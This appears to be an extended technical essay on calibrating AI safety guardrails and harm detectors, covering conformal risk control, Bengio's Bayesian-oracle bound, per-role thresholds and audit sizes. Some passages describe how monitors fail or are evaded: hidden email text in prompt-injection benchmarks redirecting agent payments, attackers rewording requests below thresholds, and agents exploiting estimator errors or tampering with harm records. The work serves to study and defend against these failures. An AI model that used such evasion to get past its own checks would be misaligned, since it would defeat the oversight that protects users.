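For the KL set, *Robust Optimization of Rank-Dependent Models with Uncertain Probabilities* (2025) shows how to derive the radius η from the sample size. With five states and 95% confidence, η is 9.49 / (2n), where n is the number of labelled cases behind the estimate. The radius of 0.023 in the example corresponds to about 206 cases. With about 680 cases, the radius would shrink to 0.007 and the full answer would just meet the ceiling of 0.02.

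This method relies on a large-sample approximation that breaks down for rare states. If the fifth state has a true probability of 0.1%, a sample of 206 cases will contain none of it about 81% of the time. Its estimated probability is then zero, so the KL set excludes the state that matters most. The Clopper-Pearson upper limit for the same sample is 1.4%. The radius also covers only sampling error, not changes in traffic.

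### Whether the choice is arbitrary

The choice of ε can decide the result. In the example, the full answer passes at ε = 0.009 and fails at ε = 0.011, and no available evidence could distinguish between those values. *What's in a ball?* (2015) argues more generally that a worst-case analysis is valid only to the extent that the choice of distance is convincing. A developer could also find the largest ε at which its product still passes and declare that value.

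The opposite complaint is that worst-case reasoning leads to refusing everything. Rockafellar warns that guarding against every possible outcome may leave no acceptable option, as when a building must withstand any earthquake. *The Risk Quadrangle in Risk Management, Optimization, Statistical Estimation, and Machine Learning* (Grechuk, Malandii and colleagues, 2025) presents ambiguity sets as a compromise between trusting one distribution and considering only the worst outcome. But the compromise is still severe for an action with a worst loss of 1, because under contamination, everything unfamiliar counts as catastrophic.

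A developer can soften that assumption by restricting ν, and Berger and Berliner study several restricted classes. Suppose that at most 10% of unfamiliar cases could be in states 4 or 5. The worst average loss for unfamiliar cases is then 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37, and the full answer's robust risk falls to 0.017, below the ceiling. However, the developer must then defend a claim about cases it has never seen, and an attacker would have a strong incentive to make that claim false.

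The best defence of ε is that a system that uses the estimated probabilities directly has still chosen a value for it. That value is zero, the least plausible one, and nobody had to take responsibility for that choice. Declaring ε at least gives an auditor a value to dispute. Eslamimehr also proves that raising ε can only remove actions from the permitted set, so a developer cannot loosen the gate by admitting to more uncertainty.

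That defence supports stating a value for ε, but it does not show that any particular value is right. Publishing the value at which the decision changes would be more informative. If a report states that "the full answer is acceptable only if ε is below 0.0099", readers can judge for themselves whether the evidence supports an ε that small, and most of the benefit of choosing a convenient ε disappears.

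Kuhn and colleagues also cite evidence that people dislike unknown probabilities. Many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls than on one with an unknown mix, even when the unknown mix might offer better odds. This preference helps explain the appeal of worst-case rules, but it only weakly supports using them, because people often choose poorly under uncertainty.

### The most pessimistic plausible hypothesis

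A contamination set surrounds a single estimate and shrinks only if someone lowers ε. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) build a set that can shrink as evidence accumulates. They start with a list of hypotheses about how the world works, each of which predicts the probability that a given action will cause harm. Each hypothesis also has a prior probability, which is updated by Bayes' rule as data arrive. Their guardrail then uses the most pessimistic hypothesis that is still plausible given the data.

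They compare this to a committee in which one unknown member is right. If the members vote, that member may be outvoted. Acting on the most worried member's prediction avoids this, because the member who is right can't predict a higher probability of harm. The method also takes into account how well each theory fits the data, so that far-fetched theories don't control every decision.

The simpler of the two results applies when observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution. The guardrail multiplies each hypothesis's current probability by the probability of harm it predicts, and picks the hypothesis with the largest product. After enough data, the probability of harm predicted by that hypothesis is at least as high as the one predicted by the true hypothesis. The theorem does not give the amount of data needed, so a developer cannot use it to tell when the protection begins.

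The other result allows the distribution to change over time, which suits an agent whose own actions affect what it observes. The guardrail ranks the hypotheses by their current probability. It keeps a hypothesis if its probability is at least a share α of the combined probability of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it. If

α < δ · (prior probability of the true hypothesis)

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true chance of harm never exceeds the highest chance predicted by any hypothesis that the guardrail has kept. This holds for every action and at every point in time.

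An invented example with three hypotheses shows what the condition costs. Each began with a prior probability of one third.

| Hypothesis | Current probability | Share of the total down to its rank | Predicted chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 70% | 100% | 1% |
| Y | 25% | 26% | 3% |
| Z | 5% | 5% | 40% |

The average prediction, weighted by current probability, is 3.5%. For 95% confidence, α has to be below 0.05 × 1/3, or about 1.7%. The guardrail therefore keeps Z, and the bound is 40%. Dropping Z would lower the bound to 3%, but that requires an α above 5%, for which the theorem guarantees less than 85% confidence.

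The true hypothesis must also be on the list with a positive prior probability. If the list is long, that prior will usually be small, so α has to be tiny and the guardrail keeps many unlikely hypotheses. If the truth is missing from the list, the bound may not hold. With independent data, the posterior then concentrates on the hypotheses closest to the truth, which may all predict too little harm. Contamination requires an ε large enough to cover the error instead of a list of hypotheses.

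Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated agent that repeatedly chose among ten actions with unknown rewards. If a reward exceeded a threshold, the agent "exploded" and the episode ended. The agent started with 1,024 equally likely hypotheses about the rewards, so 95% confidence would require an α below about 1 in 20,000. The guardrail rejected almost everything when α was close to zero, so the agent rarely exploded but earned little, while an α close to 1 let most actions through and the agent exploded often. At intermediate values, the guardrail performed much like one that used the average prediction, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

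A high rate of valid bounds could also be misleading. At large values of α, the predicted chance of harm exceeded the true chance more often than the theorem guaranteed, but mostly for less dangerous actions. For actions with a true harm probability of 50%, the guardrail usually underestimated that probability. A developer testing such a bound should therefore check it separately on the most dangerous cases.

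A guardrail that accepted any action with a harm probability up to 10% often let the agent die, even when it was given the true hypothesis. An agent that took 25 actions at that limit would have a 93% chance of dying. SAGE's ceiling also applies to each case separately, so risk can accumulate in the same way. If a million outputs a month each had an expected loss of 0.02, their total expected loss would equal that of 20,000 outputs with the maximum loss.

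Several problems remain before these theorems can be used to build a working guardrail. Bengio and colleagues give no limit on how far the bound can overstate harm, since a simple hypothesis may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. For realistic models, it is hard to calculate the posterior and to search it for the most cautious plausible hypothesis, and a complete hypothesis about the world may be too large to handle. It is also unclear how to turn a written safety rule into an event that can be assigned a probability.

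In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio argues that more computing power should help by bringing the approximate posterior closer to the exact one. More computing power would not add a missing hypothesis to the list. A neural network that estimates the posterior may also make errors that an agent could learn to exploit, and Bengio and colleagues leave open how to correct the bound for these errors.

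The method can help when harm labels are unreliable. Suppose two hypotheses differ only in that one predicts when harm occurs and the other predicts when someone records it. As long as the records are accurate, both fit the data equally well, so a developer who used only the more probable hypothesis might pick the wrong one. With a small enough α, the guardrail very probably keeps both until the first recording failure. If the hypothesis about actual harm counts tampering with the records as harmful, the guardrail can reject an action that would cause that first failure.

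## Setting a threshold with a guaranteed miss rate

Most detectors give each output a score, say from 0 to 1, and the developer flags every output that scores at or above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more harm but raises more false alarms. A developer can fix the threshold and measure the miss rate, or choose an acceptable miss rate first and look for the highest threshold that meets it. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) gives a rule for finding that threshold. The rule extends conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing in the late 1990s to attach known error rates to a model's predictions without assuming a particular distribution for the data.

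### The rule and its proof

The developer needs *n* harmful outputs that played no part in training the detector. At each candidate threshold, *x* of them score too low and count as misses. The rule picks the highest threshold for which

(x + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the target miss rate. The added 1 treats the next harmful output as if the detector will miss it.

Suppose the developer has 20 harmful outputs and a target of 5%, and the lowest three scores are 0.22, 0.41 and 0.47. At a threshold of 0.41, the detector misses one of the 20 outputs, or 5%, but the rule gives 2/21, or 9.5%, which is above the target. At 0.22, the detector misses none and the rule gives 1/21, or 4.8%, so the developer uses 0.22.

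The correction follows from how the next harmful output's score would rank among the other 20. If that output comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to land in any of the 21 places. It falls below the lowest calibration score one time in 21 and below the second lowest two times in 21, so a threshold of 0.41 would miss 9.5% of harmful outputs on average, nearly twice the target. With fewer than 19 harmful outputs, no threshold can meet the 5% target under this rule, and the developer has to flag everything.

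The same argument works for losses other than a simple miss. If a long output contains several harmful passages, for example, the loss could be the share of them that the detector overlooks. For any loss of at most *B*, the condition becomes

[n / (n + 1)] · (average calibration loss) + B / (n + 1) ≤ α

The proof starts with a developer who can already see the next case, and who picks a threshold at which the average loss over all *n* + 1 cases is at most α. The next case is equally likely to be any of them, so its expected loss is also at most α. A real developer can't see the next case and assumes the worst loss, *B*. This leads to a threshold at least as cautious, and a more cautious threshold never increases the loss. Therefore

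expected loss on the next case ≤ α

This guarantee holds at every sample size, with no extra error term. If the cases are independent and ties are negligible, the expected loss is also at least α − 2B/(n + 1), so the rule is only slightly more conservative than it needs to be.

Eslamimehr cites this theorem in SAGE but states a weaker bound, α + O(1/n), where O(1/n) is an unspecified constant divided by *n*. In the original theorem, a term of that size appears only in the lower limit. The difference matters when harmful examples are scarce. For example, the uncorrected threshold of 0.41 satisfies the weaker bound because its 9.5% miss rate exceeds the target by less than 1/20.

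The rule works with any score, including one built from several detectors. If the developer uses the highest of the scores from A, B and C, an output gets through only when all three score it below the threshold. The rule then limits the joint miss rate without assuming independence or a value for γ. Even a detector whose scores contain no information about harm can have a guaranteed miss rate, but to miss only 5% of harmful outputs, it has to flag about 95% of harmless ones.

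### An average over calibration samples

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out that the expectation in the theorem averages over both the next case and the calibration sample. A developer has only one calibration sample, which may be unlucky. If the threshold is the lowest of 20 scores, the true miss rate exceeds 5% for 36% of possible samples and 10% for 12% of them.

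More data narrows this spread but does not move it below the target. With 999 harmful outputs, the true miss rate lies between about 3.9% and 6.2% for 90% of samples, and it exceeds 5% for nearly half of them. Angelopoulos and colleagues observed a similar spread when they calibrated a model that outlines polyps in medical images. They aimed to miss at most 10% of the polyp's pixels on average. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, each with 1,000 calibration images, the share missed had a mean of 9.87% and a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. Part of that variation came from the limited number of test images.

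Every output in a month shares the same threshold, so an unlucky calibration sample affects all of them. A limit on the average miss rate also doesn't limit the miss rate for a particular output, user or type of harm.

### Guarantees for one calibration sample

A developer who wants assurance about the specific threshold in use can require the bound on the miss rate to hold with high probability over the random draw of the calibration sample. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) defines a procedure as risk-controlling if its true risk is at most α with probability at least 1 − δ. The developer calculates an upper confidence limit on the miss rate at each threshold, then picks the highest threshold at which this limit, and the limit at every lower threshold, is below α. When each harmful output is simply caught or missed, Bates and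 colleagues recommend the exact binomial (Clopper-Pearson) limit.

The usual correction for trying many thresholds on the same data is unnecessary here because lowering the threshold can't increase the misses. The chosen threshold can be too high only if the confidence limit was too low at the boundary where the true miss rate reaches α, which has probability at most δ.

The stronger guarantee allows fewer misses in calibration. The table shows the maximum for a target of 5%.

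| Harmful calibration outputs | Misses allowed, average guarantee | Misses allowed, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | No threshold qualifies |
| 59 | 2 | 0 |
| 500 | 24 | 16 |
| 5,000 | 249 | 224 |

With a calibration sample of 500 harmful outputs, the threshold chosen at 95% confidence misses about 3.4% of harmful outputs on average, compared with 5.0% under the other rule. The lower miss rate comes with more false alarms. This is probably acceptable for severe harms, because the other rule's guarantee fails for nearly half of all calibration samples, which is hard to defend to an auditor who will see only one.

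*Learn then Test* (2021) covers losses that can rise or fall as the threshold changes. The developer lists the candidate settings in advance and tests each against the hypothesis that its risk is too high. *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) sets out the steps, with a p-value of

exp(−2n · (α − r)²)

for a setting whose calibration risk *r* is below α. The developer must also limit the chance of even one false pass among all the tests. One way is to divide δ by the number of settings. *Recommendation Systems with Distribution-Free Reliability Guarantees* (2022) avoids that penalty by testing settings in a fixed order, from the most cautious onwards, and stopping near the point where the tests no longer pass.

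The choice of p-value makes a large difference for rare errors. With 500 harmful outputs, no misses and a target miss rate of 5%, the formula above gives a p-value of 0.08, so the test fails at 95% confidence. The exact binomial p-value is below one in a billion, so the test passes easily.

### Conditions on the data and the loss

All these methods require future cases to resemble the calibration cases. Conformal risk control assumes exchangeability, which means that shuffling the calibration cases together with the next case would not change their joint distribution. The high-probability methods usually assume that cases are drawn independently from one distribution. That assumption fails when several outputs come from one prompt, when a red team wrote the harmful examples but the real ones come from users, or when an attacker keeps rewording a request until it scores below the threshold.

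Because calibration uses only harmful outputs, a change in the harm rate doesn't affect the guarantee, as long as the mix of harmful outputs stays the same.

The loss must also never increase as the threshold becomes more cautious. A loss that only records whether the detector missed a harmful output meets this condition, but the loss for a system with human reviewers may not. If a lower threshold sends reviewers so many flags that they rush, they may approve harmful outputs they would have caught in a shorter queue. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when this condition fails, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever the target. They restore the guarantee by replacing each case's loss at a given threshold with its largest loss at that threshold or any more cautious one. The resulting threshold may be far too cautious if the loss moves up and down a lot.

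Finally, the labels must be correct, because the guarantee does not cover harms that the reference labels miss.

### A safe average with an unsafe group

Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond Aggregate Risk* that an average can be badly misleading when AI agents use software tools. A tool call has several fields, such as the amount and the account in a payment. If hidden text in an email changes the account, the agent sends money to an attacker, whereas untrusted text in an email's body field is often harmless. They sort fields into roles such as target, credential, command and content. A violation occurs when untrusted text changes a field against the user's wishes and the detector lets it through.

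If the violation rate over all fields is at most α and a role makes up a share *p* of the fields, that role's own rate can be as high as α/*p* when all the violations fall in that role. Target fields were about 12% of the total, so a 1% limit on the overall rate would permit violations in about 8% of them.

The tests used recorded runs of six language models on AgentDojo and InjecAgent, two benchmarks of attacks on agents. For GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a single threshold was calibrated to let through violations in an average of 10% of target fields. It let them through in 5.0% of fields over 20 random splits, and in 10.5% in a separate test on one split. On InjecAgent, the average was only 2.9%, but the system let through every attacked target field.

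The solution is to apply the conformal rule to each role separately, with its own calibration cases and limit. Rahman and colleagues compared this with four ways of choosing a single threshold, some of which gave extra weight to dangerous or rare roles, all with a limit of 1% for target fields. With the single thresholds, the violation rate rose as high as 21.2% for some models, and one of them cut an agent's task success to 0.4%. Separate thresholds kept the violation rate between 0.0% and 0.3%.

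Safety had a substantial price:

| | Successful attacks | Harmless fields blocked or changed | Tasks completed if flagged calls are rejected | Tasks completed if flagged values are replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 39.7% | 0% | 35.1% | 35.1% |
| One threshold | 6.0% | 16.4% | 27.4% | 35.0% |
| One threshold per role | 0.0% | 30.6% | 9.9% | 25.2% |

The separate thresholds had stricter limits (1% or 2%) than the single threshold (10%), which explains part of the gap between the last two rows. The tests also replayed recorded runs, so the agents could not try another route after a block.

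Separate thresholds need enough cases in every group. The lowest limit the rule can support for a role with *n* calibration fields is 1/(*n* + 1). Each model had between 145 and 531 target fields, enough for a limit of 1%, but at most 22 credential fields in any split, too few for a limit below about 4%. Rahman and colleagues therefore pooled credentials with targets and commands. The pooled guarantee is again an average, so it could hold despite a high violation rate for credentials, although they observed none.

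The same shortage would affect a developer who wanted a separate limit for each language. If 5% of harmful outputs are in languages other than English, a random sample of 500 harmful outputs contains about 25 of them. For a 5% target miss rate, the average guarantee would then require a threshold that misses none of them, and the sample would be too small for a guarantee with 95% confidence.

These violation rates are closer to an undetected harm rate than to a miss rate, because they count harmless fields in the denominator. In the benchmark, attackers targeted 85% to 94% of the target fields, so the two rates were similar. In ordinary traffic, where attacks are rarer, even a system that stopped nothing might meet the limit. Rahman and colleagues also describe calibrating on attacked fields alone, which avoids this problem.

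### Failures under changed conditions

Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, measured how often a guarantee fails when inputs come from groups absent from calibration. They studied systems that accept an input if its risk score is low enough and otherwise abstain. The guarantee limits the error rate among accepted inputs, so it is closer to a limit on elusion than on the miss rate. It holds with 90% confidence, so the error rate may exceed the limit in up to 10% of trials without violating the guarantee.

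In synthetic data with six groups, the Clopper-Pearson rule exceeded its limit in at most 1% of trials when a random split put every group in both calibration and test. When Zhou and Wang calibrated on three groups and tested on the other three, it exceeded limits of 5%, 10% and 20% in 11%, 27% and 30% of trials, respectively. The data and the rule were the same, so the failures came from the split.

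Results on real scores were mixed. Testing a detector of AI-generated images on unseen image generators raised the failure rate from 0% to between 2% and 6%, within the permitted 10%. Testing detectors of abnormal machine sounds on unseen machine types raised it from at most 2% to between 18% and 26% for three of the four scoring methods.

A few hard groups caused most of the failures. Image tests never exceeded a 20% error limit when they contained at most one of the three hardest generators, and always exceeded it when they contained all three. In the sound tests, nearly all the failures involved valves. Whether the guarantee held therefore depended mainly on which groups were missing from calibration, and a developer would not know this in advance.

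Zhou and Wang also calculated a threshold for each calibration group and used the strictest. In the synthetic data with a 10% limit, this cut failures from 27% of trials to 1%, but also cut the share of inputs the system accepted from 62% to 2%. The result is still not guaranteed for a new group that is harder than all the calibration groups.

Changing the model behind a detector can be even more damaging. Some safety classifiers read embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent text. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, trained such classifiers to recognise toxic comments, then altered the embeddings to simulate an update to the underlying model. The classifiers' ROC-AUC, the chance that a toxic comment scores higher than a harmless one, fell from between 85% and 90% to about 50%, which is no better than guessing. Average confidence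 fell only from 85% to 73%, and 72% of errors had confidence above 80%. A developer who monitored only confidence could easily overlook the failure.

The alterations were artificial and probably larger than the paper's description suggests. Sahoo and colleagues say a shift of size 0.02 turns an embedding by about one degree, but by their formula, random noise of that size in each of 896 dimensions turns it by about 30 degrees. They did not test a real update, which may therefore do much less damage. They also did not test a conformal threshold, but any threshold calibrated on the old scores would lose its guarantee.

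Recalibrating on new labelled cases restores the guarantee but not the detector's accuracy. Rahman and colleagues tested attacks that left no exact copy of the attacker's text for the detector to match. These attacks lowered one detector's ROC-AUC from 0.76 to 0.39. A single threshold set before the change then let through violations in an average of 4.8% of target fields, and 60% in the worst case. Recalibrated thresholds for each role reduced the rate to 0.04%, but only by blocking or changing 84% of harmless fields.

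They also measured the effect of the conformal correction separately from the effect of using a threshold for each role. On eight kinds of shifted data with a 2% limit, separate thresholds set before the shift always met the limit, with or without the correction. A single conformal threshold set before the shift and shared by all roles met it only 57.5% of the time. After recalibration on the shifted data, the correction raised the success rate of separate thresholds from 89.4% to 97.5%. The correction protects against errors from small samples, so there is no reason to expect it to protect against a shift.

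### Correcting for a shift

If the developer knows how the mix of cases has changed, weights can correct for it. Angelopoulos and colleagues give each calibration case a weight equal to its frequency in the new conditions divided by its frequency in the old ones. The condition on the threshold becomes

(total weight of the misses + w) / (total weight of all calibration cases + w) ≤ α

where *w* is the weight of the new case.

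Suppose a developer calibrates on 500 harmful outputs, of which 475 are in English, and the share in other languages then rises from 5% to 25%. Each English case gets a weight of 0.75/0.95, or about 0.79, and each of the others gets 0.25/0.05, or 5. With a target miss rate of 5%, the unweighted rule allows 24 misses. Under the weighted rule, four misses in other languages use up the allowance when the new output is also not in English. The 500 weighted cases contain about as much information as 271 unweighted ones, because the 25 non-English cases carry a quarter of the total weight.

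The correction assumes that harmful outputs within each language have not changed, and it still guarantees only the overall average. It fails if the new traffic includes a language that was absent from calibration, because there are no cases to weight. The weights are also difficult to estimate. Comparing old and new traffic without labels shows how the mix of all outputs has changed, but the mix of harmful ones may have changed differently. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) takes a more flexible approach that weights calibration cases by their relevance to the new one.

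If the developer knows only that the shift is limited, the guarantee has to absorb it. Rahman and colleagues give the bound

expected loss after the shift ≤ α + TV

for a loss between 0 and 1. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new distributions give to any event. To keep the expected miss rate at 5% through a shift of up to 2 percentage points, the developer has to calibrate to 3%. That takes at least 33 harmful outputs instead of 19, and it means more false alarms.

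For larger shifts this bound is too loose to be useful. In the language example the distance is 20 points, so a 5% target becomes a bound of 25%, although detector A's miss rate rose only to 9% under the same change. Angelopoulos and colleagues' version lets every calibration case have a different distribution and adds the distance for each case. With 500 cases, distances of 0.1 points each would add 50 points to the bound. Both versions require someone to justify the assumed size of the shift, as with an ambiguity set.

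Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest accounting for attacks by using the worst loss over a stated set of changes to each case. For example, a developer could rewrite every harmful calibration output in ten ways and count a miss if any version scores below the threshold. The guarantee then covers attackers who use those ten methods of rewriting, but not attackers who use others.

SAGE's policy is to suspend the guarantee when the distribution shifts. This is honest when nobody has measured the shift, but the developer still needs a way to notice it.

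### Testing on data that training has used

Conformal methods keep the calibration cases out of training, but Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *A Domain-Agnostic Scalable AI Safety Ensuring Framework*, try to get a guarantee even when training uses them. Their framework handles constraints that software cannot check with certainty, such as a rule that a chatbot's response must be harmless. For each request, it searches for the most useful action whose probability of breaking the constraint is below a user-set limit.

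A safety classifier labels each possible action. The framework estimates how often the classifier gives each label to harmful and to harmless cases, using "internal test data", a set of examples with safety labels. Bayes' rule combines these rates with a prior harm rate that the user supplies to give the probability that an action is harmful given its label. This probability is again closer to elusion than to a miss rate, and it will be too low if the prior is too low.

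Training also uses the internal test data, so the classifier may do better on those examples than on new ones. To compensate, Kim and colleagues use "conservative testing". For each test example, they consider every output within a distance ξ of the classifier's actual output. A harmful example counts as a miss if any output in that range would mean "harmless", and a harmless example counts as correctly labelled only if every output in the range would mean "harmless". Both rules raise the estimated risk.

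They prove that this gives a valid upper bound if ξ is "sufficiently large". How large ξ must be depends on how sharply the classifier's output can change between similar inputs and on how well the test data cover the inputs, both of which are hard to establish for a language model. In the chatbot experiment, they set ξ to 200,000 divided by the number of test examples. A developer who chose too small a value would get a bound that looks rigorous but may be false. Keeping a separate calibration set avoids this problem but leaves less data for training.

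In the chatbot experiment, the small language model OPT-1.3B wrote 16 candidate answers to each prompt, and an even smaller classifier labelled them. The framework chose an answer that met the limit or, if none did, replied that it could not answer. The share of harmful answers stayed below every limit tested. Kim and colleagues report that safety improved by up to 28, 140 and 3 times over earlier methods at similar performance. These figures appear to follow the order of their three experiments, which would make the chatbot's improvement the smallest. Another model supplied the harm labels, so the result applies to harm as that model classifies it.

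They also derive an upper bound on how much internal test data the method needs. To keep both kinds of classification error below a level *a*, the expected number of examples is at most a constant times *a* raised to the power −*d*, where *d* is the number of dimensions of the input. With ten dimensions, halving the error level multiplies this bound by 1,024. Text usually has hundreds of dimensions or more when a model converts it to numbers, so for a chatbot the bound is so large that it guarantees very little, though the method may need far fewer examples in practice.

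## A complete bound worked through

The running case now has every part of a full claim. Detector A flags 2,000 of the month's 1,000,000 outputs, A, B and C miss at most 5%, 8% and 10% of harmful outputs, and any one flag blocks an output. The calculation has four lines:

1. Allowing for chance variation, A flags at most 2,090 outputs per million.
2. A catches at least 95% of harmful outputs, so at most 2,090 / 0.95 = 2,200 outputs are harmful.
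3. All three detectors miss at most a share *J* of the harmful outputs.
4. At most 2,200 × *J* harmful outputs get through.

| Assumption about overlap | Largest *J* | Undetected harmful outputs |
|---|---|---|
| The detectors miss independently | 0.04% | 1 |
| A common cause affects at most 1% of harmful outputs | 1.04% | 23 |
| None | 5% | 110 |

All three answers use the same flags and the same tests of A, B and C, so the 110-fold spread comes entirely from the assumption about overlap. Each answer limits the average rate, and the count in a single month can be higher. If the average rate were 0.9 per million, the limit under independence, about 6% of months would still have three or more undetected harmful outputs.

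### Dividing the permitted error

If the developer uses five confidence limits, each with a 5% chance of error, the whole claim is guaranteed to hold with only 75% confidence. To reach 95%, the developer has to divide a total error chance of 5% among all the inputs, now including the flag rate. This works even if the errors are related, so the developer can test all three detectors on the same harmful outputs.

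The claim that assumes nothing about overlap has two uncertain inputs, the flag rate and A's miss rate, so each gets 2.5%. The independence claim also uses the miss rates of B and C, so each of its four inputs gets 1.25%. The common-cause claim adds γ as a fifth input, so each gets 1%.

Suppose the developer's tests are just large enough to give the original limits at 95% confidence. A caught all 59 harmful outputs it was tested on, B caught all 36 and C caught all 29. Reviewers found no common cause in 299 other harmful outputs. The table shows how the limits change when the same tests must support a joint claim.

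| Input | 95% each | No assumption (97.5% each) | Independence (98.75% each) | Common cause (99% each) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags per million | 2,075 | 2,090 | 2,103 | 2,107 |
| A's miss rate | 5.0% | 6.1% | 7.2% | 7.5% |
| B's miss rate | 8.0% | not used | 11.5% | 12.0% |
| C's miss rate | 9.8% | not used | 14.0% | 14.7% |
| γ | 1.0% | not used | not used | 1.5% |
| **Undetected harmful outputs** | | **135** | **2.6** | **38** |

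These tests therefore justify figures of 135, 2.6 and 38. To get back to 110, 1 and 23, the developer needs somewhat larger tests. At 99% confidence, limits of 5%, 8%, 10% and 1% require 90, 56, 44 and 459 clean results respectively. The required number grows slowly as the permitted error shrinks because it depends on the logarithm of that error. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) shows that cutting the error share tenfold, from 5% to 0.5%, raises the sample for a 1% limit only from 299 to 528.

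Dividing the 5% unequally often gives a better result. A million outputs measure the flag rate so precisely that its limit hardly changes, even at 99.9% confidence. If the developer gives the flag rate 0.1% and A's miss rate the other 4.9%, the claim with no assumption falls from 135 to 112 without any new labels. For the common-cause claim, giving γ 4%, each detector 0.3% and the flag rate 0.1% lowers the result from 38 to 31. As Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari point out, the developer has to fix the shares before looking at the labels. Otherwise it could try several divisions and report only the lowest result.

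Splitting the error is safe but can give a much looser bound than necessary. Li (2026), in *Certified computation of Buehler confidence limits for system reliability*, considers a system that works only if both of its components work. One component has passed all six of its tests and the other all eight. At 90% confidence, multiplying separate limits for the two components gives a system reliability of at least 42%. A joint calculation instead finds the lowest system reliability at which the combined results would not be too surprising, which raises the bound to 68%.

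For the joint calculation, a computer has to search all combinations of component reliabilities for the worst one that still fits the data, and stopping the search early gives an overly optimistic figure. Li's algorithm keeps a limit that is valid whenever the search stops, but Li ran it only on problems with one or two components. In the running example, the joint calculation would improve the claim with no assumption only slightly, because the unequal split already recovers most of the loss.

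### Which input drives the result

The next table starts from the original figures and changes one input at a time.

| Change | Independence | Common cause | No assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 23 | 110 |
| γ is 0.1% instead of 1% | 0.9 | 3 | 110 |
| γ is 2.3% | 0.9 | 51 | 110 |
| A catches at least 80% instead of 95% | 4 | 30 | 209 |
| Reference labels find only 90% of harm | 12 | 36 | 354 |
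| Reference labels find only 80% of harm | 49 | 76 | 660 |
| Reviewers remove the false alarms from A's flags | 0.4 | 11 | 53 |

For the common-cause claim, γ drives the result. Halving all three miss rates would lower it only from 23 to 21.5.

The 2.3% in the table is the earlier estimate for detectors as similar as Haiku and Opus, where a common cause accounts for 46% of A's misses. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) applies the beta-factor model to AI systems that audit one another and arrives at the same proportion. When each reviewer misses 10%, a common cause accounts for about 4.6 percentage points of that.

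With no assumption about overlap, errors in the reference labels raise the limit the most. If the labels cover only 80% of harm, A's miss rate could be 24% instead of 5%, and the limit rises sixfold. If detector A is weaker, the limit rises less, partly because B's 8% then becomes the smallest miss rate.

In the rows based on reference labels, the other two columns are too low to trust, because A, B and C may all miss the same harms that the labels miss. In the worst case, all of the missing 20% belongs in γ, which raises the common-cause figure from 76 to about 570.

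### The same claim from a direct audit

The alternative is to label a random sample of the roughly 998,000 outputs that got through. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give the number of labels needed if none of them turns out to be harmful:

labels = N · (1 − 0.05^(1/m))

Here *N* is the number of unflagged outputs and *m* is one more than the limit the developer wants to claim. If the developer labels about 3,000 unflagged outputs and finds none harmful, the limit is near 1,000 undetected harmful outputs, nine times the 110 from the calculation. Matching the limit of 110 takes about 27,000 labels, again with no harmful outputs found. Matching the limit of 23 takes about 117,000, and matching the limit of 1 would mean labelling more than three quarters of the month's traffic.

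The audit also has to find no harmful outputs in its sample. If B and C missed all 50 of the harmful outputs that A missed, the true count would be well under 110, but an audit of 27,000 would have only about a one-in-four chance of finding none.

Choosing outputs more cleverly can't reduce the number of labels much. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove a minimum number of labels for any audit that is valid whatever the detectors miss, even one that picks each output based on the labels so far. To support a limit of 110 and almost always pass a system with no undetected harm, an audit must label about 8,500 unflagged outputs on average. They also prove that labeling only flagged outputs can't support a useful limit.

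The four-line calculation uses far fewer labels because it takes A's sensitivity from a separate test and assumes that the harm in that test resembles the harm in the traffic. The figure of 110 requires a test on only 72 harmful outputs, with no misses. But finding those 72 by labelling random traffic, at a harm rate of 0.1%, would take about 72,000 labels, well over twice as many as the audit. The calculation therefore saves labels only when representative harmful examples are already available, or when one test can be used for many months.

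Outside safety, using a judge often saves no labels. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* compares the human labels needed to calibrate a judge with those needed to measure a model's accuracy directly, at equal precision. Each of eight models judged the answers of the other seven. The judge saved labels in only 6 of the 56 pairings on a text benchmark, and in none on a benchmark with images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, yet calibrating it took four times as many labels as a direct audit. These comparisons favour the judge by assuming that judgments are free and unlimited and that finding enough wrong answers costs nothing. However, they concern common errors, and a direct audit needs many more labels when harm is rare.

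Imperfect labels affect the audit less. If reviewers recognise at least 80% of the harmful outputs they see, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari divide the audit's limit by 0.8, which raises it from 1,000 to 1,250. The same weakness in the reference labels raised the earlier figure from 110 to 660. But the 80% has to hold for the harmful outputs that got past the detectors, and those are likely to be the hardest to recognise.

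The audit is therefore better when traffic has changed, attackers are adapting, or nobody knows how much the detectors overlap. The calculation usually takes less work for a developer that needs a low limit every month and has a good, current set of harmful examples.

A small audit is also a good check on the calculation. If the rate of undetected harm were at most 110 per million, a sample of 3,000 unflagged outputs would contain two or more harmful ones less than 5% of the time, so finding two would be strong evidence that an assumption had failed. A sample with no harmful outputs would do little to confirm the bound, because that would happen about 22% of the time even if the rate were 500 per million.

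### What SAGE tested

Eslamimehr proves the joint-miss bounds used here and also reports an experiment that measured how ten language models respond to difficult requests. The experiment used no detectors, so it doesn't test the bounds.

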